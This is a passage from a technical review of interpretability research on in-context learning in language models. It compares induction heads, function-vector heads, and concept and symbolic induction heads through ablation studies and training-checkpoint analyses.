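These accuracies are averages over six tasks and count only questions that the model could answer after ten intact examples. In GPT-J, adding one vector made up for the missing examples more than half the time. This also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began by asking what a word means, adding the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

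Adding the function vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. An induction head copies the answer, whereas function-vector heads indicate which task to perform and other components produce the answer. Function-vector heads are therefore a better candidate for abstractive tasks such as giving opposites.

Function-vector heads and induction heads can look alike on few-shot prompts. In GPT-J, the top function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and an induction head that matches the last colon to earlier colons would also attend there. On other texts with repeated tokens, only some of these function-vector heads behave like induction heads.

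The list of heads also depends on the method used to select them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares this method with another, and on one task only two heads out of ten are the same.

### Two kinds of head in 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. To avoid testing the heads on the same tasks they used to find them, they computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

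In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no head in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The lack of overlap in the seven models is weaker evidence that the two groups are distinct than it seems, because small groups can easily share no heads by chance. In four of the models, 2% of the heads is at most three. In the largest Pythia model it is about 20, and two random groups of 20 would usually share none.

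Induction scores and function-vector scores are nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, the typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranks similarly high on function-vector score. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

### Ablation with exclusion

Because of this correlation, disabling many induction heads also disables function-vector heads. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, so the top 10% by induction score is 102 heads. A function-vector head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores ranks about 72nd, so it is disabled too.

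In their initial ablations, Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy most, but that disabling induction heads also hurt it more than disabling random heads did. The effects of the two ablations became more similar as they disabled more heads and the two sets increasingly overlapped.

They then repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they disabled induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads and disabled the next induction heads on the list instead. When they disabled function-vector heads, they likewise skipped any in the top 2% of induction heads.

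In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads with exclusion reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced it a lot, and the difference between the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

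The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads worsened it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The choice of metric accounts for much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who used the token-loss difference in their ablations.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in two ways. First, the function-vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, though on other tasks, while the induction score measures only attention to random tokens. Second, the researchers count a head that does both jobs as a function-vector head, so it stays active when they disable induction heads. The result therefore shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without the heads that are *only* induction heads, but the remaining heads may still use induction.

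### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They disabled the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared the effect with that of disabling random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model labels letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat a pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In other tasks, it labels pairs of words by category, such as a fruit and an animal. The table gives some of the accuracies for Llama-3-8B.

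| Task | Intact | Top 1% disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Similar effects appeared on ordinary classification tasks. Ten examples help Llama-3-8B judge whether a sentence is subjective. Disabling the top 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of that benefit, while disabling random heads removed 11.8%.

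Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) provided less direct support in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They estimated how much each attention head in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights, matters for 14 tasks, then removed heads, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The heads removed first accounted for little of the model's total prefix-matching ability, so the important heads also tend to be better at induction.

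Yin and Steinhardt cite both studies as showing that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. But Bansal and colleagues chose which heads to remove by importance, not by induction score. We would also expect the overlap they found if function-vector heads produce the few-shot accuracy and happen to have fairly high induction scores.

Yin and Steinhardt offer three explanations for the earlier results: researchers measured in-context learning differently, used small models, and did not control for the correlation between induction heads and function-vector heads. Only the correlation could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they measured accuracy directly and used larger models than Yin and Steinhardt did.

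Disabling just 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B, or ten heads, causes a 32-point drop that even the correlation doesn't easily explain. If the model's top induction heads overlap with its top function-vector heads by at most 15%, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, only one or two of the ten are function-vector heads. For the correlation to explain the drop, those one or two would have to cause most of it.

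The choice of tasks may explain more. Induction heads detect repetition, so without them the model may fail to detect the repetition in X H X H, whatever it has learned from the examples. With ten examples, disabling the top 1% lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 24 to 32 points on three tasks with repeating letters, but by only 3 to 5 points on word pairs with two labels. Accuracy also fell by 23 to 25 points on word pairs with four labels, so repeated letters can't fully explain the drops.

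In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer also appears in the prompt, while Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive. Induction heads may matter more when the model has to pick one of the labels in the prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova also left the induction heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy usually fell about as much as when they disabled the heads, and often more in InternLM2-20B. They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. But at the prompt's last colon, this method blocks attention to the labels after earlier colons, where function-vector heads also attend. Repeating the ablations on these tasks with exclusion would be more informative.

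### Step 1,000 and step 16,000

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores and few-shot accuracy at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

| What happens | Step | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear and few-shot accuracy starts to rise | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Function-vector heads appear | about 16,000 | 34 billion |
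| Training ends | 143,000 | 300 billion |

Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector scores and accuracy rose gradually until the end of training. The order was the same in all seven models, but the size of the gap is less certain. Eight checkpoints leave long stretches of training unobserved, and Yin and Steinhardt don't state a threshold for either date.

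Accuracy therefore rises for about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads clearly appear. One likely reason is that the model copies labels from the examples. Suppose five of the 19 test tasks had two possible labels each. A model that copied one of the two labels at random would get half of those questions right, which would bring its average accuracy to 13% even if it failed every other task.

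An ordinary billion-parameter model, trained with Pythia's settings for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, offers some evidence of this. At step 19,900, it averaged 20.6% accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks after five examples. The average was 15.1% when none of the examples had the same answer as the new question. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

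That fall exaggerates the role of copying. With only two labels, leaving out the right one means that every example has the wrong one, which makes it look as if the answer is always the same. On forming plurals, where examples rarely contain the answer, the model scored 63.9% either way. Copying labels can explain only some of the early accuracy.

The model also learns words and facts during this period, and it can't name a country's capital if it hasn't learned it, however many examples it sees. Function-vector heads may also begin to help before their scores are high enough to stand out. Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations on finished models, so we don't know how much accuracy depended on induction heads earlier in training, such as at step 4,000. It may have depended on them heavily then and hardly at all by the end.

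### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through training and found that many of the final function-vector heads once had high induction scores, about as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. The function-vector heads' induction scores later fell while their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

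The timing alone makes induction heads more likely to turn into function-vector heads than the reverse, because most induction heads form before any function-vector heads exist. But the reverse was possible, since Xu found that models also develop new induction heads late in training.

Xu found that some induction heads turned into attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of any text. Disabling them after this change no longer affected copying. Other induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying still relied on them.

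Many heads change around the time function-vector heads form. In Pythia 1B, the number of attention sinks rose from 14 of 128 heads at step 3,000 to 38 at step 10,000 and 74 at the end of training. A falling induction score alone therefore doesn't show that a head is becoming a function-vector head. A rise in the same head's function-vector score is better evidence, but Yin and Steinhardt don't report what share of early induction heads showed both changes.

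### Precursors or mixtures

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two interpretations. One is that induction heads are precursors to function-vector heads. On this view, a model learns induction first because it is simpler, uses it to develop the function-vector mechanism, and then relies on it less because the new mechanism works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear in training, the conversion of some induction heads into function-vector heads, and the small effect of disabling pure induction heads in finished models.

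However, some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so a head doesn't need to go through an induction stage first. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also reports that function-vector heads still develop when training suppresses copying. It describes the evidence from converted heads as correlational.

The other interpretation is that function-vector heads still perform induction but combine it with something else. A head's attention weights add up to one, so if it starts attending to other positions as well, its induction score falls even though it can still perform induction. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that disabling function-vector heads without significant induction scores still lowers few-shot accuracy a lot. If induction were an essential part of the mechanism, those heads should matter less.

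This objection is weaker than it seems, because exclusion spared only the top 2% of induction heads. A head ranked just below them counted as a pure function-vector head. However, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, so a head could outrank 93% of the others and still do little induction. Testing the mixture interpretation would require the induction scores of the disabled heads.

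The two interpretations could also hold for different heads. If the precursor interpretation is right for even some of them, induction heads help few-shot learning develop but aren't needed afterwards, and ablating heads in a finished model couldn't reveal that.

### Grown and looped models

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores in two unusual kinds of model. A grown model starts training with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of four, and the copies then train separately. A looped model runs the text through the same block of layers more than once. They compared these with ordinary models in three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights.

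Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads. At the largest model size, ablation with exclusion also reproduced the pattern in Yin and Steinhardt's study. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference. But when the researchers disabled larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on its design as well as its size.

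Since the grown model's layers are copies of earlier ones, Kapl and colleagues could trace its heads back to the original four layers. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads descend from two third-layer heads that were already strong induction heads before the first duplication. Six of its 12 strongest function-vector heads descend from two fourth-layer heads. So at least half of the top function-vector heads did not develop from the two strongest early induction heads. They may still have gone through an induction stage, if the two fourth-layer heads had weaker induction scores early on.

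The grown model finished with lower function-vector scores than the ordinary model but did better on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt similarly found no clear relation between function-vector scores and model size, although disabling the heads hurt larger models more. The score is useful for finding the heads within a model, but it does not reliably show which of two models learns better from examples.

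The study can't show when the first induction heads formed. In the largest models, the regular checkpoints were 2,000 steps, or about 4.7 billion tokens, apart. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form after about 0.7 billion tokens, long before the first of these checkpoints. Kapl and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints miss this transition. They also trained each language model only once. Their results support the order in which the two kinds of head appear, but can't show whether the gap is as long as in Pythia.

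## Verbatim copying, word translation and abstract patterns

Olsson and colleagues suggested that an induction head could translate by matching a word to its counterpart in another language and promoting a translation of whatever came next. That rule works one token at a time, but many words split into different numbers of tokens in different languages. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues at Northeastern University give the example of potatoes. The French term splits into four tokens, starting with "p" and "ommes", while the English word splits into "pot" and "atoes". None of the French tokens corresponds to "pot" or "atoes", so even a head that matches tokens by meaning would have nothing to match.

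Feucht and colleagues found that models also have heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They call these concept induction heads, and call the familiar kind token induction heads.

### Scoring heads on the next token and the one after

The team tested four models of similar size trained on very different amounts of text: Pythia-6.9B (0.3 trillion tokens), Llama-2-7B (2 trillion), OLMo-2-7B (4 trillion) and Llama-3-8B (more than 15 trillion).

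To find concept induction heads, they used words and names with several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the first line of a prompt is "lamp river waxwing" and the second is "lamp river w". The researchers record a head's output at the second "river". They then run the model on an altered prompt, in which random tokens replace the first line, and insert the recorded output at the same place. The head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax" after "w":

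$$P(c_2 \mid \text{altered prompt, output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{altered prompt}),$$

where $c_2$ is the word's second token. They average this over 1,024 names and terms. At "river", a head that copies one token at a time passes on only "w". If its output there also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it probably encodes the whole word. For the token copying score, the researchers use random tokens instead of a word and measure the rise in the probability of the first one.

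The effects on the second token are tiny. In Llama-2, the strongest concept head raises the token's probability by 0.0011, and the next strongest raises it by about a tenth as much. Some heads also raise the probability of the second token in a random sequence, but by at most a third as much as the best heads do for real words. The score is therefore better for ranking heads than for showing what they contribute.

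Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2 is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". This makes sense because models tend to collect a word's meaning at its last token. Across all of Llama-2's heads, the token copying score correlates with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlates with attention to the end of the next word (0.44).

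The two copying scores are negatively correlated in three of the four models, and only a few heads in each model rank high on both and seem to do both kinds of copying. The translating head that Olsson and colleagues described, which also had a high prefix-matching score, may have been one of them.

### Disabling each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words in another language, followed by the English translations of the first nine. The models had to supply the tenth. In other versions, they had to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words, or exactly copy a list of English words or random tokens. The researchers disabled the top-ranked heads of one kind and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

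| Task in Llama-2-7B | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls sharply | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, because each of two abilities can fail while the other survives. If translation were simply the harder task, losing any heads might make it fail first, but that wouldn't explain why copying random tokens fails while translation survives.

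The comparison comes from the dual-route model of reading, according to which people can recognise a whole word or sound it out from its letters. People who develop deep dyslexia after a brain injury may understand a written word but say a related one, such as "parrot" for "canary". People with surface dyslexia, by contrast, can read words only by sounding them out.

A model can copy an English word by either route, so disabling one set of heads does little damage. As with backup heads, one or both sets may still contribute when nothing is disabled. Disabling both sets together would test this better.

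Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2 paraphrased a sentence that it had been copying exactly, for example changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3 rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that did the same thing. However, the team chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. The other models got the Python code wrong, and OLMo-2 and Pythia reproduced none of the words in a list they were asked to repeat.

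Concept heads and token heads are also less clearly separated outside the Llama models. In OLMo-2, disabling concept heads also impaired copying of random tokens. In Pythia, disabling token heads also impaired performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two mechanisms may not have fully separated in Pythia because it was trained on much less text.

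Disabling concept heads in Llama-2 did less damage to translation when the test used French words of only one token. Token heads may help with such words, as Olsson and colleagues' idea of approximate matching would predict. The case for a separate mechanism is strongest for words of two or three tokens.

### Translation needs a meaning and a language

Concept heads seem to supply the meaning of a translated word but not its language. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows this with a prompt that asks Llama-2 to translate the Spanish "niño" (child) into Italian. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads from this prompt and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a Japanese word to be translated into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Across many words, this worked best with the top 80 heads.

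Function-vector heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. But moving the outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian.

Disabling function-vector heads also damaged translation, as we would expect if the model needs one set of heads for the meaning and another for the language. This supports the idea that a delay between copying and translation arises because translation needs both sets. A model could have working token heads, and even concept heads, but still translate poorly because it doesn't yet represent which language to use. The two roles aren't fully separate, however, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept copying score also has the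 highest function-vector score.

### Concept heads during training

Feucht and colleagues tracked both copying scores through the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia. In OLMo-2, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores before they became concept heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia. The team plotted the four strongest heads of each kind in each model but did not report when either score began to rise, so the length of the delay is uncertain. They also did not measure the models' translation accuracy, which could have improved earlier or later than the scores.

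The OLMo-2 heads could have started by copying tokens and changed later, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest function-vector heads do. A head that already attends to the start of the next word would have to shift its attention only a few tokens to reach the word's end. Earlier layers would also need to have assembled the word's meaning there, so the shift might not happen until those layers can do this.

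But a strong token-copying stage may not be necessary. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that concept heads still develop in a model whose training discourages literal copying. That model translated words no worse than an ordinary one, but both did badly. It got 6.1% of answers correct, and the ordinary model got 4.3%.

Pythia's induction heads form after only about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, so if its two mechanisms are partly fused because it trained on too little text, they separate very slowly. Repeating the ablations on OLMo-2 at around 300 billion tokens would help test this. If the mechanisms separate with more training, disabling OLMo-2's token heads should damage translation at that checkpoint but not at the end of training. If translation is undamaged at that checkpoint too, the difference between the models more likely comes from their designs or training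 data.

### Patterns without repeated words

Some patterns can't be completed by copying a token or a meaning from an earlier example. After "lamp river lamp" and "nine cloud nine", the correct completion of "stone fox" is "stone". The examples share no words, but each follows the rule ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. If the examples had followed the rule ABB, the answer would be "fox".

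Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama-3-70B, which got 95% of such problems right after two examples. They describe three steps:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each example. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first one and pass on its place in the example, which marks the third item as an A.
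2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each example and pass on its role, A, as the role of the missing item.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the item with that role in the unfinished example and copy it. (Yang and colleagues identified these heads with this task, not with the needle test for long texts.)

To separate an item's role from its identity, the researchers used pairs of examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When the researchers inserted certain heads' outputs from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer that fits the first prompt's rule. Disabling the top-ranked heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, whereas nearly all the low-ranked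 heads had to be disabled for the same effect. The outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score has a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they computed the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB problems, so both scores measure how much a head's output at the end of the prompt affects the answer to one kind of problem. A comparison using function-vector scores from other tasks, such as antonyms, would be more convincing.

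### Dating the symbolic mechanism

Yang and colleagues studied only a fully trained model, and nobody seems to have measured when symbolic induction heads form during a language model's training. Function-vector heads appear in Pythia at about 34 billion tokens, but using that figure for symbolic induction heads would mean relying on a correlation from one task in a much larger model.

Li and Webb (2026) made the closest attempt in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems with one example each. The models formed symbol abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored both items of the unfinished example at the final position and gradually transformed this information until the correct item determined the output. Li and Webb suspect that models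 need training on a greater variety of rules to develop the other two kinds of head.

Their experiments do show that a model can learn to solve these problems long before it uses abstract roles to do so. At the third item of the example, the researchers replaced the average representation of one role with that of the other. The flip rate, measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy, is how often this made the model give the answer that the other rule requires.

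| Tokens in the vocabulary | Flip rate at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 or more | Close to 100% |

With much more training, the flip rate of the models with small vocabularies also rose sharply. These models had first learned a solution that depended on the particular tokens and later replaced it. So if a language model starts to complete ABA patterns at a certain checkpoint, that doesn't mean its symbolic induction heads formed then.

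The flip rate depends on how freely tokens change roles, as well as on vocabulary size. When each token had appeared only as an A or only as a B in training, the models still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero. Words in ordinary text often have preferred roles too, though much less rigid ones, so a large vocabulary may not be enough to make language models use abstract roles from the start.

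### What the name "induction" covers

The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that people define the term in two ways, either by a head's mechanism or by its behaviour. The post argues that writers introducing induction heads often explain the mechanism and then say that these heads matter for in-context learning, a claim about heads that meet the behavioural definition. The names "concept induction head" and "symbolic induction head" broaden the term's use further.

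| Kind of induction head | Attends to | Passes on | Overlap with token induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The token after an earlier match | That token | |
| Concept | The end of the word after an earlier match | The word's meaning | Small, but larger in OLMo-2 and Pythia than in Llama |
| Symbolic | The last item of each example | That item's role | Very weak correlation in Llama-3-70B |

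Token, concept and symbolic induction heads are largely different heads, and they probably don't share a circuit either. If "river waxwing" is split into the tokens "river", "w", "ax" and "wing", a previous-token head marks "w" as preceded by "river", but it marks "wing" as preceded by "ax". A concept induction head that attends from a later "river" to "wing" must therefore find it in some other way. Symbolic induction heads, unlike token induction heads, need symbol abstraction heads before them to assign the roles and retrieval heads after them to turn a role back into a word.

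Verbatim copying, word translation and ABA patterns share a form of computation: find a matching place earlier in the prompt and pass on what was there. Yang and colleagues use "induction" even more broadly, for any prediction of the next token from which items followed which in the prompt. In that sense, the three probably share a mechanism, but this is little help in predicting when each should appear, because two sets of heads can carry out the same kind of computation and still form at very different times.

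The claim that induction heads handle verbatim copying, word translation and abstract patterns is more informative if it means that the same heads do all three. For translation, this seems wrong in the fully trained Llama models, which can still translate after the heads that copy single tokens are disabled. It may be partly right about how translation develops, because some of the heads that copy whole words in OLMo-2 copied single tokens earlier in training.

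## Resuming a recalled sequence and continuing it

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models to resume an interrupted number sequence when prompted by a label. The models learned to predict the second value after the label earlier in training than the first. They seem to make the two predictions in different ways, even though both look like part of one act of recall.

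### Interrupted sequences

Each value in a sequence is a list of five numbers, and a fixed rule turns it into the next value:

$$x_{i+1} = U x_i$$

Each sequence has its own randomly chosen matrix *U*, which rotates or reflects the value without changing its length. If a value had two numbers instead of five, it could be the position of a clock hand, and a rule could be to move the hand three hours forward each time. In the example below, the hand moves three hours at a time in sequence A and two in sequence B.

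| Label | Values |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 |
| A | 10, 1 |

To resume sequence A, the model has to predict 10 after seeing only the label. To continue A, it has to predict 1 after also seeing the 10. It could make the second prediction without the label, because the next value was 10 in A and 8 in B, so a 10 must belong to A.

A simple induction head can't resume the sequence because it would match the label A to its earlier occurrence and copy the value after it, which is 1. The model instead has to find where A stopped and apply A's rule.

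The training examples have 251 positions and mix segments from up to 25 sequences. The labels change meaning between examples, so the model has to learn them from the prompt. In the tests, the model sees ten values of each sequence, which is enough to work out the rule exactly. Daniels and colleagues measure the squared error of each prediction, which is about 1 for a model that always predicts zeros.

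### When each ability appears

The main model has 2.42 million weights. Its predictions of the second value improved fairly gradually, and with two earlier sequences in the prompt, the error was about 0.02 after 20 million training examples. The error on the first value stayed high and then fell abruptly, starting at about 15 million examples with one earlier sequence and about 25 million with five.

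Daniels and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 212,000 to 10.7 million weights, and the larger ones needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence. But the smallest model also processed 2,048 examples per update, compared with 512 for the main model. If Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads applied here, this difference alone would make the smallest model need 2.4 times as many examples as the main one. The smallest model also had a learning rate about ten times higher, which may have had the opposite effect.

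The onsets are much closer across model sizes when expressed as pretraining loss, here the average error on new examples like those in training. All four models began to continue sequences at a loss slightly above 0.1 and to resume them at about 0.065. Since the loss falls as the models learn, models of every size began to continue sequences before they began to resume them. In one comparison, the smallest model began to resume at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. A companion paper, *Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall*, explores the idea that the onset of an ability depends largely on this loss.

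However, learning to resume a sequence also lowers the loss, so the loss is not an independent measure of training progress. Given how the team built the training examples, an average of about five of the 251 positions hold the first value of a resumed sequence. An error of 1 at each of these positions adds about 0.02 to the average loss.

By the end of training, the order of difficulty had partly reversed. After 62.5 million examples, the error on the first value was about 0.015 regardless of how many sequences the prompt contained. The error on the second value grew with the number of sequences, and with 19 sequences it was larger than the error on the first.

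### Misleading labels

To find out what the main model relied on, Daniels and colleagues gave it four kinds of prompt that did not appear in its training.

| Change to the prompt | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| The label belongs to a different earlier sequence | Error rises at the point in training where it normally falls | Almost no change |
| All earlier sequences lead to the same next value | Model learns to predict it at the usual time | With two sequences, error near 1 instead of 0.01 |
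| The label is new, but the sequence is an old one | Error stays near 1 | No change until about 30 million examples, then error rises sharply |
| The label is old, but the sequence is new | Model follows the misleading label | Same as with a correct label |

In the clock example, the first change puts the label B before 10. A model that has learned to resume wrongly predicts 8 after B, but it still predicts 1 after 10. So it uses the label to predict the first value and the preceding value to predict the second.

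The second change is a stricter test. Suppose sequence B is 4, 6, 8, so A and B both lead to 10. Only the label now shows whether 1 or 12 comes after the 10. A model that had used the label to recall A's rule would still predict this correctly, but the trained model did not. Even its third prediction was much worse than usual, although the step from 10 to 1 had by then revealed the rule. The model is therefore far from perfect at inferring the sequence from the values.

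The third change shows that the label has some influence on later values. Shortly after the model learned to resume, an unfamiliar label began to make it treat an old sequence as new. It had apparently learned to start afresh when it saw such a label, but could not use a familiar label to look up the rule for the second value.

### Pruning the connections

Daniels and colleagues also searched for the connections inside the model that each prediction needs. Their method, Edge Pruning, removes as many connections as possible while keeping the error on one prediction low.

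| Connections kept | Error on first value | Error on second value |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, selected for the first value | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, selected for the second value | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two selections have no connection in common, and each does much worse on the prediction it was not selected for. The errors are better evidence than the lack of overlap, because Li and Subramani found that two search methods can produce quite different circuits for the same task. Two searches for the first value might also share few connections, and running that search twice would show how much overlap to expect. Selections with no connection in common can also involve the same heads, since different connections can link the same heads.

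The pruned model came from an earlier training run with a different distribution of rules, and the team used only one arrangement of five sequences. The pruning supports the results obtained with misleading labels, but it would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

### The first and second words of a translation

To see whether a language model shows the same gap, Daniels and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on 100 Spanish sentences. Each prompt contained two Spanish sentences with their English translations, then a third to translate. The Spanish sentences followed the label "X:" and the English ones "Y:". For one prompt, the correct answer was "They made accusations about the platform", so the model had to predict "They" first and then, given "They", predict "made".

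Accuracy on the first token jumped at around step 50,000, which is about 210 billion training tokens by Gao and Gao's conversion for this model. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When "Spanish:" and "English:" replaced the arbitrary labels, accuracy on the first token rose enough to close the gap. Before step 50,000, then, the model could already begin a translation, but it couldn't work out from two examples with arbitrary labels that it should translate.

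The team also replaced the last "Y:" with "Z:", a label new to the prompt. Accuracy on the second token stayed the same, while accuracy on the first varied widely between checkpoints. This fits the results from the number sequences, but the second token of a translation is also easier to predict for other reasons. The model can tell from "They" that the answer is in English, which concept induction heads alone would not supply. English grammar also makes a verb likely after "They", whatever the Spanish sentence means. Testing the second token with the Spanish sentence removed would show how much of the accuracy comes from the English alone.

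Trained language models also provide some evidence that starting an answer differs from continuing it. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses task vectors, which, like function vectors, specify the task a model should perform. A vector fitted to the position just before the answer improved translation and summarisation when the researchers added it only at that position. When they added it before every token of the answer, the model did worse than with no vector and no examples. This suggests that a signal that helps start an answer can interfere with continuing it, though it doesn't show that different heads do the two jobs.

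### Task demands and the training signal

Task demands alone could make continuing appear before resuming. When predicting the second value, the model has all the information it had when predicting the first, plus the first value itself. Having more competing sequences also delayed resuming by about 10 million examples.

But heavier demands on one mechanism can't easily explain the results with misleading labels. If the model recalled the rule from the label and then used it for both values, a wrong label should have worsened both predictions. The second value also shouldn't be harder to predict than the first when the prompt contains 19 sequences. Mistaken attribution explains the number-sequence results better, because what looks like one ability to recall a sequence is at least two. It is less clear which explanation fits OLMo. Familiar labels removed the delay, as the task-demands explanation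 predicts, but they also let the model use what it had learned about the words "Spanish" and "English" instead of learning the labels from the prompt.

The label-based mechanism may have come second because of how models are trained. When a model predicts the next token during training, it is given the correct earlier part of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed how this can keep a model from learning to start an answer. They gave models a list of links that formed several roads out of a central point, and asked for the route to a given goal. To choose the first stop, the model must determine which road leads to the goal. After that, it can use each stop to look up the next one in the list, much as an induction head would.

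In most cases, the models learned to follow a road almost perfectly but chose the first stop at random, so with five roads they were right about a fifth of the time. The models did far better when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the route backwards, because only one road leads back from the goal. Hiding the earlier stops during training also helped on some easier maps. The networks could therefore represent a solution, but the later stops were so easy to predict that too little training signal remained for them to learn the first.

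Daniels and colleagues suggest something similar for their sequences. Inferring the rule from recent values works at most positions, so training rewards it early, and its success reduces the pressure to learn a better method. Only about 2% of positions require the model to resume a sequence. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) also finds that the training data influence how soon attention focuses on a few important tokens, as it probably must for the model to use a label. One could test Daniels and colleagues' suggestion by giving the first value after each label more weight in training. If resuming then appeared before continuing, the original order would reflect the training signal more than the difficulty of the two predictions.

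### Averaging over the tokens of an answer

The average loss over many tokens can hide when a model learns each one. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a fairly short period, and then levelled off. These drops came at different times for different tokens, so the average loss fell smoothly.

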